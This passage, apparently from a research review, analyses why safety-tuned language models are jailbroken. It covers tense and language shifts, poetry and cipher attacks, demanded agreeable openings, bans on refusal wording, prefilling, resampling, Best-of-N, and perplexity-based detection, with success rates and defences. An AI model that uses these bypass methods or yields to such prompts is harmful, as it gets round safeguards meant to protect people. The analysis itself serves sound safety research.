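Andriushchenko and Flammarion also say that refusal training generalizes better across languages than across tenses, citing earlier studies for the result on languages. This is a problem for a simple distribution-shift explanation, because a past-tense question shares most of its words with the original request, while a translation may share none. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. If so, a prompt could look very different from the tuning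 data and still be close to it in the model's representations. They didn't measure these representations, so this remains a hypothesis.

Refusals don't always carry over to other languages. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests in English, Welsh and Tamil to several models. GPT-4o failed on 10% of the requests in English, 24% in Welsh and 8% in Tamil. Claude 3 Haiku failed on 1%, 6% and 18%, while two Gemini 1.5 models failed on 2% or 3% of the English requests and none of the others. The Welsh and Tamil rates have standard errors of up to six points, but the models clearly differ. A language's rarity on the web doesn't explain these differences by itself, since it is the same for every model.

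### The same request in a different structure

A change of tense can change what a good answer would be, as with the history student. Broomfield and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing inputs with the same meaning. They say that a model's safety generalises across a transformation $T$ if

$$\text{safe response to } x \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe response to } T(x)$$

for every input $x$. The transformation might translate the request, spread it over several messages or turn its text into an image.

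For conversations, they used 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six versions. Each version put the instruction in one message or several and asked for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. For images, they made 13 versions of each of 500 instructions. They counted an attack as successful if a scoring model found any harmful engagement in any of its runs, which is a lenient standard.

On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% over several messages, but which attacks worked differed greatly between the two. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one. The gap in average success rates was larger for images, at 16.4% for a single image and 28.4% for several. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 10% for plain text to 50% when the request was hidden in a colour code across several images. Gemini 1.5 Flash,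 however, failed less often when text was split across several images, on 30% of requests compared with 72% when the same text was in a single plain image.

Poor understanding also complicates these comparisons. Image attacks in Welsh and Tamil had a combined success rate of 8.58%, compared with 22.35% for the English versions. The lower rate may not mean better safety, because Broomfield and colleagues found that the models properly understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images. It is odd that the success rate was three times the rate of understanding, and the lenient scoring may have counted some confused answers as harmful.

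They also tested a defence that provides more direct evidence about causes. GPT-4o first rewrites each input as a plain English instruction. If it refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal, and otherwise GPT-4o answers the original. The defence cut the success rate from 44% to 6% on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative from Nvidia, cut the success rate to 7% but blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

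Unlike the past-tense experiment, this one left the model's parameters unchanged. GPT-4o could already refuse these requests but failed to do so when they came in the original format. That's good evidence that the format contributed to the failures. However, the rewriting step also tells the model to state the core intent of the input, and perhaps thinking about intent caused some of the improvement. A version that stated the intent but kept the images would help to separate the two effects.

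An unfamiliar format can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Broomfield and colleagues put such requests into similar images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of them. They suggest that ciphers may be more common in safety training than in pretraining, so a model learns to treat the cipher itself as a warning. Whether or not this is right, input far from ordinary text can make a model more likely to comply or more likely to refuse, depending on what its training associated with the nearest familiar cases.

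### Ordinary prompts, poems and combinations

Language games, which alter words according to a rule, as Pig Latin does, are similar to encodings. Peng et al. (2024) conclude in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* that what a model learns from safety training fails to generalise across linguistic formats, which is another example of mismatched generalization.

Other researchers look for gaps in coverage among ordinary-looking prompts. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024) started with harmful questions that a safety-tuned model refuses. They had an untuned model answer each one, then asked another model which questions might lead to those answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to some of the new questions, though no one had written them to get around its refusals.

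Ren and colleagues use the term "natural distribution shift" for benign-looking prompts that are related to a harmful request. To attack a model, they find people, books or movements connected with a harmful topic and ask about them, moving gradually toward the topic over up to five turns. They make three such attempts per request. The attack succeeded 77.7% of the time on average across the six models tested, and 60% of the time against o1-preview, even though that model reasons before it answers.

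They describe these prompts as in distribution for pretraining but not covered by safety training. Encodings, which they class as malicious shifts, look much stranger but had almost stopped working on the newer models. Strangeness therefore did not predict success in their tests, which counts against the claim that strangeness makes prompts succeed. Coverage could still explain both results if developers had added encoded requests to the safety data but not conversations of this kind.

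Ren and colleagues found support for that explanation when they fine-tuned models on conversations from their attack. The models became much more robust to it but somewhat less useful. However, the attack also differs from the others in ways unrelated to coverage. It divides a request into parts that may each be reasonable to answer, and an optional step rewrites questions that the model refuses. We therefore can't attribute its higher success rate to the distribution of its prompts alone.

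Poetry seems an ideal case of mismatched generalization, because it is plentiful in pretraining text and presumably rare among examples of refusal. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested harmful requests in verse on 25 models. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The researchers also automatically converted 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, into verse. These succeeded about 43% of the time, with rates up to 18 times those of the prose originals.

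*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) attributes the effect to a style that is rare in alignment data, and notes that the poetry study had not yet been peer reviewed. For the proprietary models tested, this explanation is a guess, because outsiders can't inspect their data. Poems also tend to replace plain terms with metaphors, so they may remove cues for refusal as well as introduce a rare style. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by the same group as the poetry study, still attributes the poems' success mainly to mismatched generalization but suggests that competing objectives probably also contribute.

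Safety tuning that covers individual attacks may not cover combinations of them. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with several attack methods, which succeeded 14.3% of the time individually and 71.4% of the time when combined. These rates equal one seventh and five sevenths, so the test set may have been very small. The result fits a gap in coverage, because there are far more combinations than methods and no tuning set can include them all. But Shida and colleagues designed the combination to overload the model's handling of conflicting instructions, and that overload, rather than unfamiliarity, could explain the higher success rate.

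### How tuning might select a narrow rule

None of these experiments explains why a model trained to refuse plain requests would learn a rule that stops at plain requests. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe one way this could happen. They treat a model as a mixture of policies, each of which is a rule for responding to prompts:

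$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the model follows policy $i$. On this account, training can change the weights without changing the policies.

In the simplest version, each policy has a score $\eta_i$, and its weight is $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training prompts, and $\bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$ the average for the whole mixture. Reinforcement learning then changes the scores at the rate

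$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight grows relative to the other. A policy's behaviour outside the training prompts does not affect its weight, because the equation does not include that behaviour.

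A hypothetical model with three policies before safety tuning illustrates what this could mean for jailbreaks. A broad policy, with a weight of 20%, refuses harmful requests in any form. A narrow one, with 30%, refuses only plain ones, and a compliant one, with 50%, refuses nothing. The developer then rewards refusals of plain harmful requests. The broad and narrow policies receive the same reward, so the tuning data doesn't distinguish them. When the compliant policy's weight has fallen to 1%, the equation gives the narrow policy about 82% and the broad one 17%. The model now refuses 99% of plain harmful requests but answers about 83% of encoded ones. If the broad and narrow policies' starting weights were swapped, the same tuning would produce a model that answers only about 18% of encoded harmful requests.

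In this example, the failure is possible because safety tuning did not cover the prompt, but pretraining determines how bad it is. That would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, while models from separate runs on the same data differed more. The fit is loose because their experiment wasn't designed to test for mixtures of policies.

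Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the selection effect in a small experiment with harmless multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

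The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model began to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. The results under label A show that the model could still answer the questions, but it had learned to refuse them under label B. Larger models behaved the same way, as did models that had to distinguish two real question sets instead of artificial labels.

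Another version used years as labels. Each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones, and none answered questions from 2027. Training on 2025 questions restored the answers for 2025, and training on 2026 questions then restored those for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Similarly, a developer who patches jailbreaks one format at a time could find that the patches don't carry over to new formats.

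Barzdukas and colleagues built the competing policies into their models, so their results show that training can select among policies, not that safety tuning does so in practice. They describe the work as an existence proof and don't expect natural failures to resemble it closely. The past-tense experiment could have provided a partial test, because adding past-tense refusals might have strengthened either a policy of refusing harmful requests in any form or one that covers only the present and past tenses. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their tuned models only on those two tenses. Testing the same models on future-tense, translated and encoded requests would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

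## Failures on familiar prompts: competing objectives and repeated sampling

Some jailbreaks leave the harmful request in plain English. The attacker adds an instruction about how to answer, or adds nothing and resends the same request until the model complies. These attacks are hard to reconcile with the claim that distribution shift causes jailbreaks, because safety tuning covers plain harmful requests best.

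### Competing objectives

A chat model has to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes it impossible to do all three. Wei and colleagues call this failure mode competing objectives. Unlike mismatched generalization, it can occur even on the kinds of prompts that safety tuning covered.

One attack of this type tells the model to begin its response with a cheerful agreement. Developers train models to follow harmless instructions, and writing a cheerful sentence is harmless, so the model tends to write it. In pretraining text, a refusal hardly ever follows an enthusiastic agreement, so the most probable continuation is an answer.

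Another attack tells the model not to use the wording of refusals, such as apologies and disclaimers. A model that follows these rules is less likely to start with a typical refusal. If it starts to answer instead, it is again more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

A short calculation shows how such a conflict could cause failures even on prompts that the model met in training. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version, $\pi_0$. Wei and colleagues point to a penalty of this kind in the training of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

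$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If we treat "refuse" and "answer" as the only two responses, and a refusal earns $\Delta r$ more reward, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{answer} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{answer} \mid x)} \cdot e^{\Delta r/\beta}.$$

Suppose that $\Delta r/\beta$ is 7, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1,100. If the earlier model refused a plain request 10% of the time, the tuned model refuses it 99% of the time. But if the prompt demands an opening that makes an answer 10,000 times as likely as a refusal under the earlier model, the tuned model refuses only about 10% of the time. Both refusal rates are optimal for this reward and penalty, so more training on the same prompts with the same reward wouldn't help. The developer would have to reward refusals more or weaken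 the penalty. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and we chose the numbers, so the calculation shows only that such failures are possible without distribution shift.

Wei and colleagues tested both attacks, and altered versions of them as controls, on the 32 requests from their Base64 experiments. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
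|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Demanded opening: agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Demanded opening: neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |

A demand for a greeting is about as unusual as a demand for an agreement, so if the prompt's strange format caused the failures, both should have worked about equally well on GPT-4. The agreement worked for seven requests and the greeting for two, but by a standard significance test, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The ban worked for eight requests and its inversion for none, which is very unlikely to be chance. That comparison is less clean, though, because the inverted rules include an instruction to consider apologising, which pushes the model towards refusal. Together, the two controls support Wei and colleagues' explanation, but neither is conclusive.

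Where an instruction appears can matter as much as its wording. GPT-4 refused all 32 requests when a popular role-play text was in the user's message, but answered 53% of them when the text was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Competing objectives could explain this if GPT-4 gives more weight to instructions in the system prompt. But harmful system prompts may have been rare in its safety tuning, so distribution shift could also explain it.

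The results for Claude suggest that training can settle some of these conflicts in favour of refusal. No role-play attack worked on it, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It also refused a harmless question in the same role-play frames, so this resistance probably came with some over-refusal. But at least one of the other attacks they tested succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

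Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what training optimises, and they suggest bringing human values into pretraining. The calculation above supports their claim about larger models when the reward and penalty are fixed, but it doesn't rule out that a developer could solve the problem by changing them.

### Safety tuning a few tokens deep

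Wei and colleagues' explanation depends on models continuing to answer once they have started. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency and traced it to "shallow" safety tuning, which mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its responses began with one of two stock refusal phrases.

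The probability of a harmful answer $h$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$, is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then looks safe in tests, because it almost never writes $h_1$. But the second factor may be as large as it was before safety tuning, and an attacker who can get $h_1$ into the answer will often get the rest.

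Qi and colleagues found that models behave roughly like this. They compared the probabilities that Llama-2 and Gemma models gave to each token of harmful answers before and after safety tuning. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens but much less for later ones.

They also made untuned models begin their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase they tried, the harmful share of answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had apparently learned from pretraining how to continue a refusal. Safety tuning therefore only needs to make a model start with a refusal to do well on a test of plain requests.

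The opposite experiment is an attack called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial services have allowed it too. Without a prefill, the tuned Llama-2 model almost never answered the harmful instructions. It continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time after 40. Optimised suffixes exploit the same weakness less directly, since they are usually selected to make an agreeable opening likely, and the model then produces the rest.

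Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary training leaves this gap. People who write example answers don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

### Attempts to make refusals deeper

The obvious repair is to add training examples that start harmfully and end in a refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary ones. Half the time, the refusal followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer; otherwise it came immediately. The success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of GCG suffixes also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one benchmark and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another.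 The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only slightly.

They compared the new model with the original one, so some of the improvement may have come from extra safety training of any kind. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) has a better comparison, because its baseline also received safety tuning, with refusals at the start of the answer only. Its method, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. One resembles Qi and colleagues' examples. The other trains the model to produce a refusal word after every token of a harmful answer. For a request $q$, a safe response $r$ and a harmful response $\hat r$, the loss is

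$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})\Big],$$

where $k$ is random. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 70B with each part alone and with both, and judged the answers by hand. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Standard tuning | Harmful openings | Refusal word at every position | Both |
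|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request as a text to complete | 95% | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| Automated prompt search | 74% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Cipher with harmful examples | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks from the web | 41% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Rewording by another model | 76% | 78% | 36% | 24% |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 86% | 88% | 28% | 21.5% |

Harmful openings alone helped most against text completion, where the model continues existing text, but did nothing against rewording or the coding task. We should expect this pattern if the missing examples caused only some of the failures.

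Refusal training at every position helped against all six attacks. But with both parts of the method, the model's over-refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, so some of the gain may have come from the model being more willing to refuse any request. Adding 200 borderline examples cut over-refusal to 18.0% and left the average attack success rate at 13.2%, compared with 70.6% after standard tuning. Both the borderline examples and the over-refusal test questions came from XSTest, so over-refusal might fall less on other harmless requests.

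These repairs can fail when the harmful opening is longer than those in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B tuned by Qi and colleagues' method. With a harmful opening of 500 tokens, the tuned model refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four benchmarks, while the original model almost never refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

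Chat software places a marker at the start of each of the model's turns. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which requires no retraining, inserts another copy of this marker in the middle of the answer. After 500 harmful tokens, the inserted marker made Gemma 2 refuse 79% to 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 95% of the time. In another version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker and stops the answer if it detects harm. This version stopped at least 99.7% of the harmful continuations on Gemma 2 and wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers to XSTest's harmless questions.

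The classifier learned from labelled examples, so its accuracy shows that the model contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. Inserting the marker alone was more informative. It showed that the model could still refuse after hundreds of harmful tokens, but usually did so only when the text looked like the start of a new turn, where safety tuning had trained it to refuse.

Special examples may not be the only way to make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference tuning with the standard form. On the paper's measure, the staged version reduced the probability of unsafe tokens 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response. It also resisted prefilling better. The paper's explanation is the deeper effect, which is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out other differences between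 the two methods as the cause.

### A shift in partial answers

A defender of the causal claim can argue that all this is still distribution shift. A language model generates each token from the prompt and the answer so far, so its input at step $t$ is the pair $(x, y_{<t})$. Safety tuning includes many harmful requests followed by the beginning of a refusal, but hardly any followed by the beginning of a harmful answer. The prompt $x$ can therefore be familiar while the pair lies outside the support of the tuning data.

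With this reply, the causal claim explains much more, including prefilling and the second half of Wei and colleagues' mechanism, in which the model carries on after a demanded opening. It also predicts that training on harmful openings should help against attacks that work through the opening and do little against others, which is roughly what happened in the experiments on decoupled refusal training. The decline at 500 tokens also fits, since Qi and colleagues' training examples had harmful openings of at most 100 tokens.

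Counting partial answers as a source of distribution shift makes the claim harder to test. Safety tuning rarely includes answers with harmful beginnings, so whenever a tuned model writes a harmful answer, for whatever reason, it soon reaches a partial answer that its tuning didn't cover. Nearly every jailbreak then involves a shift, and finding one is no evidence of what went wrong. The model also generates these partial answers itself, so their distribution changes during training and depends on how the model samples its words. Nobody can measure this kind of shift from prompts alone.

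The reply is also incomplete, because it covers only what happens after the first harmful token. That is enough for prefilling, where the attacker writes that token. When the model writes it, we need another explanation for why it did so, such as a conflict between objectives or chance.

The claim remains testable if its defender says in advance which partial answers were missing from the tuning and which attacks should weaken once the tuning includes them. A defender who had predicted that adding harmful openings to the tuning would stop the coding attack would have been wrong. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* attributes that attack's success to a different shift, one in the prompts. This explanation may be right, but it needs its own evidence.

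### Sending the same request again

Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, an attacker can simply keep sending the same request. If the model responds safely 99.9% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The average failure rate over many requests doesn't determine how well this attack works. If request $b$ gets a harmful answer with probability $p_b$ on each attempt, the success rate after $K$ attempts is

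$$\text{ASR}(K) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[1-(1-p_b)^K\big].$$

One model might fail 0.1% of the time on every request, while another fails 10% of the time on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%, but if an attacker tries each request 1,000 times, the first model fails at least once on 63% of requests and the second on 1%.

Hu and colleagues used this attack on 100 unaltered requests, sampling 1,000 answers to each. It succeeded on 33% of the requests with Llama 3 8B and 27% with Qwen2.5 14B. The models may also fail on the other requests, but too rarely to show up in 1,000 answers.

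A language model judged the answers, and rare mistakes by the judge add up over so many attempts. If it flagged one safe answer in 2,500 as harmful, that alone would produce a success rate of 33%. However, the same attack succeeded for at most 2% of requests on the adversarially trained versions of both models. A constant rate of false alarms can't explain that difference, but the rate may be lower for those models if their refusals are blunter and easier to judge.

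Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to remove the last small chance of failure. If we treat refusing as a single choice, the loss for a refusal with probability $P$ is $-\log P$. This is 0.69 when the model refuses half the time and only 0.001 when it refuses 99.9% of the time. Raising that rate to 99.99% would reduce the loss by only 0.0009, but it would cut an attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts from 63% to about 10%.

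Shallow tuning makes repeated sampling more effective, as Qi and colleagues point out. To give a harmful answer, a model must fail to refuse at the start and then continue complying. In an invented example, a model that fails to refuse 0.2% of the time and continues in half of those cases has a failure rate of 0.1%. If recovery training cuts the chance of continuing to 3%, the failure rate falls to 0.006%. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then about 6% in 1,000 attempts, but still about 70% in 20,000.

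Qi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested an attack that samples many answers while varying settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Training Llama-2 on their recovery examples cut the attack's success rate from 54.9% to 11.3% on one benchmark and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. Most of the harmful answers had therefore depended on what the model did after a bad start, but the training didn't remove the bad starts.

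### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking submits many random variants of a request, with changes such as scrambled words. Hu and colleagues gave it the same budget of 1,000 attempts per request, and it succeeded for 99% of requests on Llama 3 8B and 98% on Qwen2.5 14B.

Misspelled prompts were given the same number of attempts and the same sampling temperature as unchanged requests, but their higher success rate could come from their variety rather than from being out of distribution. Trying many different versions can help the attacker even when the changes don't make the model less safe on average. Suppose 1% of the altered versions always work and the rest never do. Sending 1,000 different versions then succeeds almost every time, while sending one random version 1,000 times succeeds for only 1% of requests, although the average chance per attempt is 1% in both cases.

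Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a model that separates these sources of randomness. It borrows from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier when heat gives them enough of a push. The probability that version $a$ of request $b$ gets a harmful answer is

$$p_{b,a} = \min\!\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier shared by all versions of the request, $\eta_{b,a}$ is an extra barrier that varies randomly between versions, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. If an attacker creates $N$ versions and samples $M$ answers to each, the success rate is

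$$\text{ASR}(N,M) = \mathbb{E}_b\Big[1-\big(\mathbb{E}_a[(1-p_{b,a})^M]\big)^N\Big].$$

Each new version has a new $\eta_{b,a}$, whereas resampling an old version tries the same barrier again. For small $M$, extra answers help as much as extra versions, but they help less as $M$ grows. In Biroli's fits, this decline begins after on the order of $e^{\mu_\alpha}$ answers, where $\mu_\alpha$ is the average shared barrier. This is about 2 answers for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. If the models that Hu and colleagues tested behave similarly, this would help explain why 1,000 answers to one prompt achieved so much less than one answer to each of 1,000 versions.

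Biroli also disputes an earlier result about how success grows with $N$. He credits Hughes and colleagues (2024), who introduced the attack, with finding that it follows a power law. Power laws can arise simply from averaging over requests of different difficulty. The chance that one request survives $N$ attempts is about $e^{-Np}$, which falls exponentially. But if the density of requests with a low success probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{c-1}$, then the average survival rate for large $N$ is proportional to

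$$\int_0^\infty p^{c-1}e^{-Np}\,dp \;\propto\; N^{-c}.$$

In Biroli's model, very resistant requests are rarer than this assumption implies, so the exponent isn't fixed. In his data it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. He fitted the model to at most 100 versions of each request and used it to predict the results for 10,000. Its error in predicting the share of requests that survived was 0.09 orders of magnitude for each of two Qwen models, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for a rival formula that does imply a power law. A developer who tests a few hundred attempts and extrapolates with a fixed power law would overestimate how safe the language model is against a persistent attacker.

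The statistical fit doesn't establish the physical picture, and some answers counted as harmful may not be. People who checked a sample of the answers that Biroli's main judge had flagged as jailbreaks considered only 14% harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The prediction to 10,000 attempts also worked with the stricter judge, but the absolute success rates changed greatly. The same concern applies to Hu and colleagues' 99%, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this type of attack benefited especially from false alarms. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model instead of changing the words' spelling, though he reports that the same structure appears with altered characters.

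He also found that versions of a request with the same average amount of noise had widely different success rates, which bears directly on the causal claim. A linear predictor using the model's internal activity before it began answering explained 69% of the variation in success rate on held-out data. The specific changes the noise made therefore mattered, and knowing only that a prompt was noisy would not have been enough to predict whether it would work.

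### The precedent from image recognition

Research on image classifiers offers a reason to take random failures seriously. Ford and colleagues (2019) linked a classifier's error rate under random noise to the existence of adversarial images close to the original. The geometry is simplest if a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. If the original lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, and each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of an error is

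$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% therefore puts the boundary only $2.3\sigma$ away. In an image with 10,000 pixel values, the total length of the noise is typically about $100\sigma$. An attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change about 43 times smaller than the noise, which mostly points in directions that don't matter.

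On this view, random and adversarial errors have the same source, and an adversarial search finds the nearest error. If the same holds for language models, occasional success with random misspellings would suggest that a directed search could succeed with fewer changes. The analogy is loose, since attackers change text in discrete steps and no one has shown that the boundary between refusing and answering is flat. It also doesn't cover resampling an unchanged request, where only the answer varies.

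### What the causal claim can absorb

A fair test for each failure is whether it would disappear if safety tuning covered the input well. Prefilling failures largely would, since training on a few hundred examples reduced the attack's success rate to a few per cent, at least for openings of the length used in training. The causal claim can account for these failures, but only if the reference distribution includes partial answers.

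It is still unclear whether failures from competing objectives reflect gaps in training coverage or the training objective itself. A developer could test this by training the model to refuse harmful requests that demand a particular opening or forbid refusal wording, and steadily increasing the number of such examples. If failures fell to the level seen with plain requests without much over-refusal, the conflict would look like another gap in coverage. If they levelled off well above that level, the cause would more likely be the objective, as in the calculation above. Claude's record on role play suggests the first outcome for some attacks, but no one outside Anthropic can check what it was trained on.

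Best-of-N probably works partly because the altered spelling is unfamiliar and partly because the prompts vary. Comparing the average success rate of a single altered prompt with that of a single unaltered one would separate these effects directly. If the altered prompts succeed more often, unfamiliar spelling contributes to the failures. If the rates are equal, the attacker gains only from variety.

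The causal claim can't account for failures that come from resampling unchanged requests. An attacker could send the same prompts used in safety tuning, in the same proportions, so that the density ratio is 1 for every prompt. With enough attempts, some would still get harmful answers, because the model's chance of failing on them is small but not zero. A shift in partial answers may explain why the model continues a harmful answer, but not why it starts one. Hu and colleagues' experiment only approximates this case, because its requests came from a public benchmark and Meta hasn't published Llama 3's tuning data. Anyone could run the exact test on Olmo 3, whose tuning prompts are public, by sending each harmful prompt 1,000 times.

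## Whether adversarial prompts look unusual

If jailbreaks work because they are out of distribution, a good measure of unusualness should score attacks higher than ordinary prompts, and successful attacks higher than failed ones. The first prediction holds for some kinds of attack, but the few direct tests of the second have given it little support. Even if both held, unusualness might not cause attacks to succeed, because a search for effective prompts could produce strange text as a by-product.

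Most studies of this question report a detector's AUROC (the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless prompts higher than attacks.

### Perplexity

The standard measure of how unusual a text looks is its perplexity under some reference language model $P$. For a prompt $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

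$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

Suppose the reference model gives the three tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/3} \approx 4.6$. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from about 4.6 equally likely options. If the last token had a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.2, the perplexity would be about 126.

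Optimised suffixes stand out clearly by their perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a finding by Alon and Kamfonas that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. A simple threshold also caught some harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that also uses prompt length.

An average over a long prompt can hide a strange suffix. If 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 follow 180 tokens with a perplexity of 10, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only

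$$(1000^{20}\cdot 10^{180})^{1/200} = 10^{1.2} \approx 16.$$

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, calculated the perplexity of every run of ten consecutive tokens in a prompt and filtered prompts by the highest value. The filter easily detected most of the attacks they tested, including some that use long templates of fairly fluent text. But a fluent attack that preserved the meaning of the request was only about as detectable as the original request. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged only three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%), so the false-alarm rate on other traffic could be quite different.

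Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that used methods such as role play and hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The researchers report zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records come from running the same 100 prompts at five thresholds with six models. The result is also partly true by definition, because they chose to study attacks with perplexity in the range of ordinary text. It still shows that many jailbreaks in circulation have perplexity in that range.

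A prompt with low perplexity can still fall outside the safety-tuning distribution, because the model used to measure perplexity learned from general text rather than safety-tuning data. The results for fluent attacks are therefore evidence against the claim that jailbreaks are strange text, but safety tuning may still have failed to cover these attacks.

### Activity inside the model

Detectors can also use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Two prompts that look alike as text may produce different activations, so a fluent attack could still produce unusual ones.

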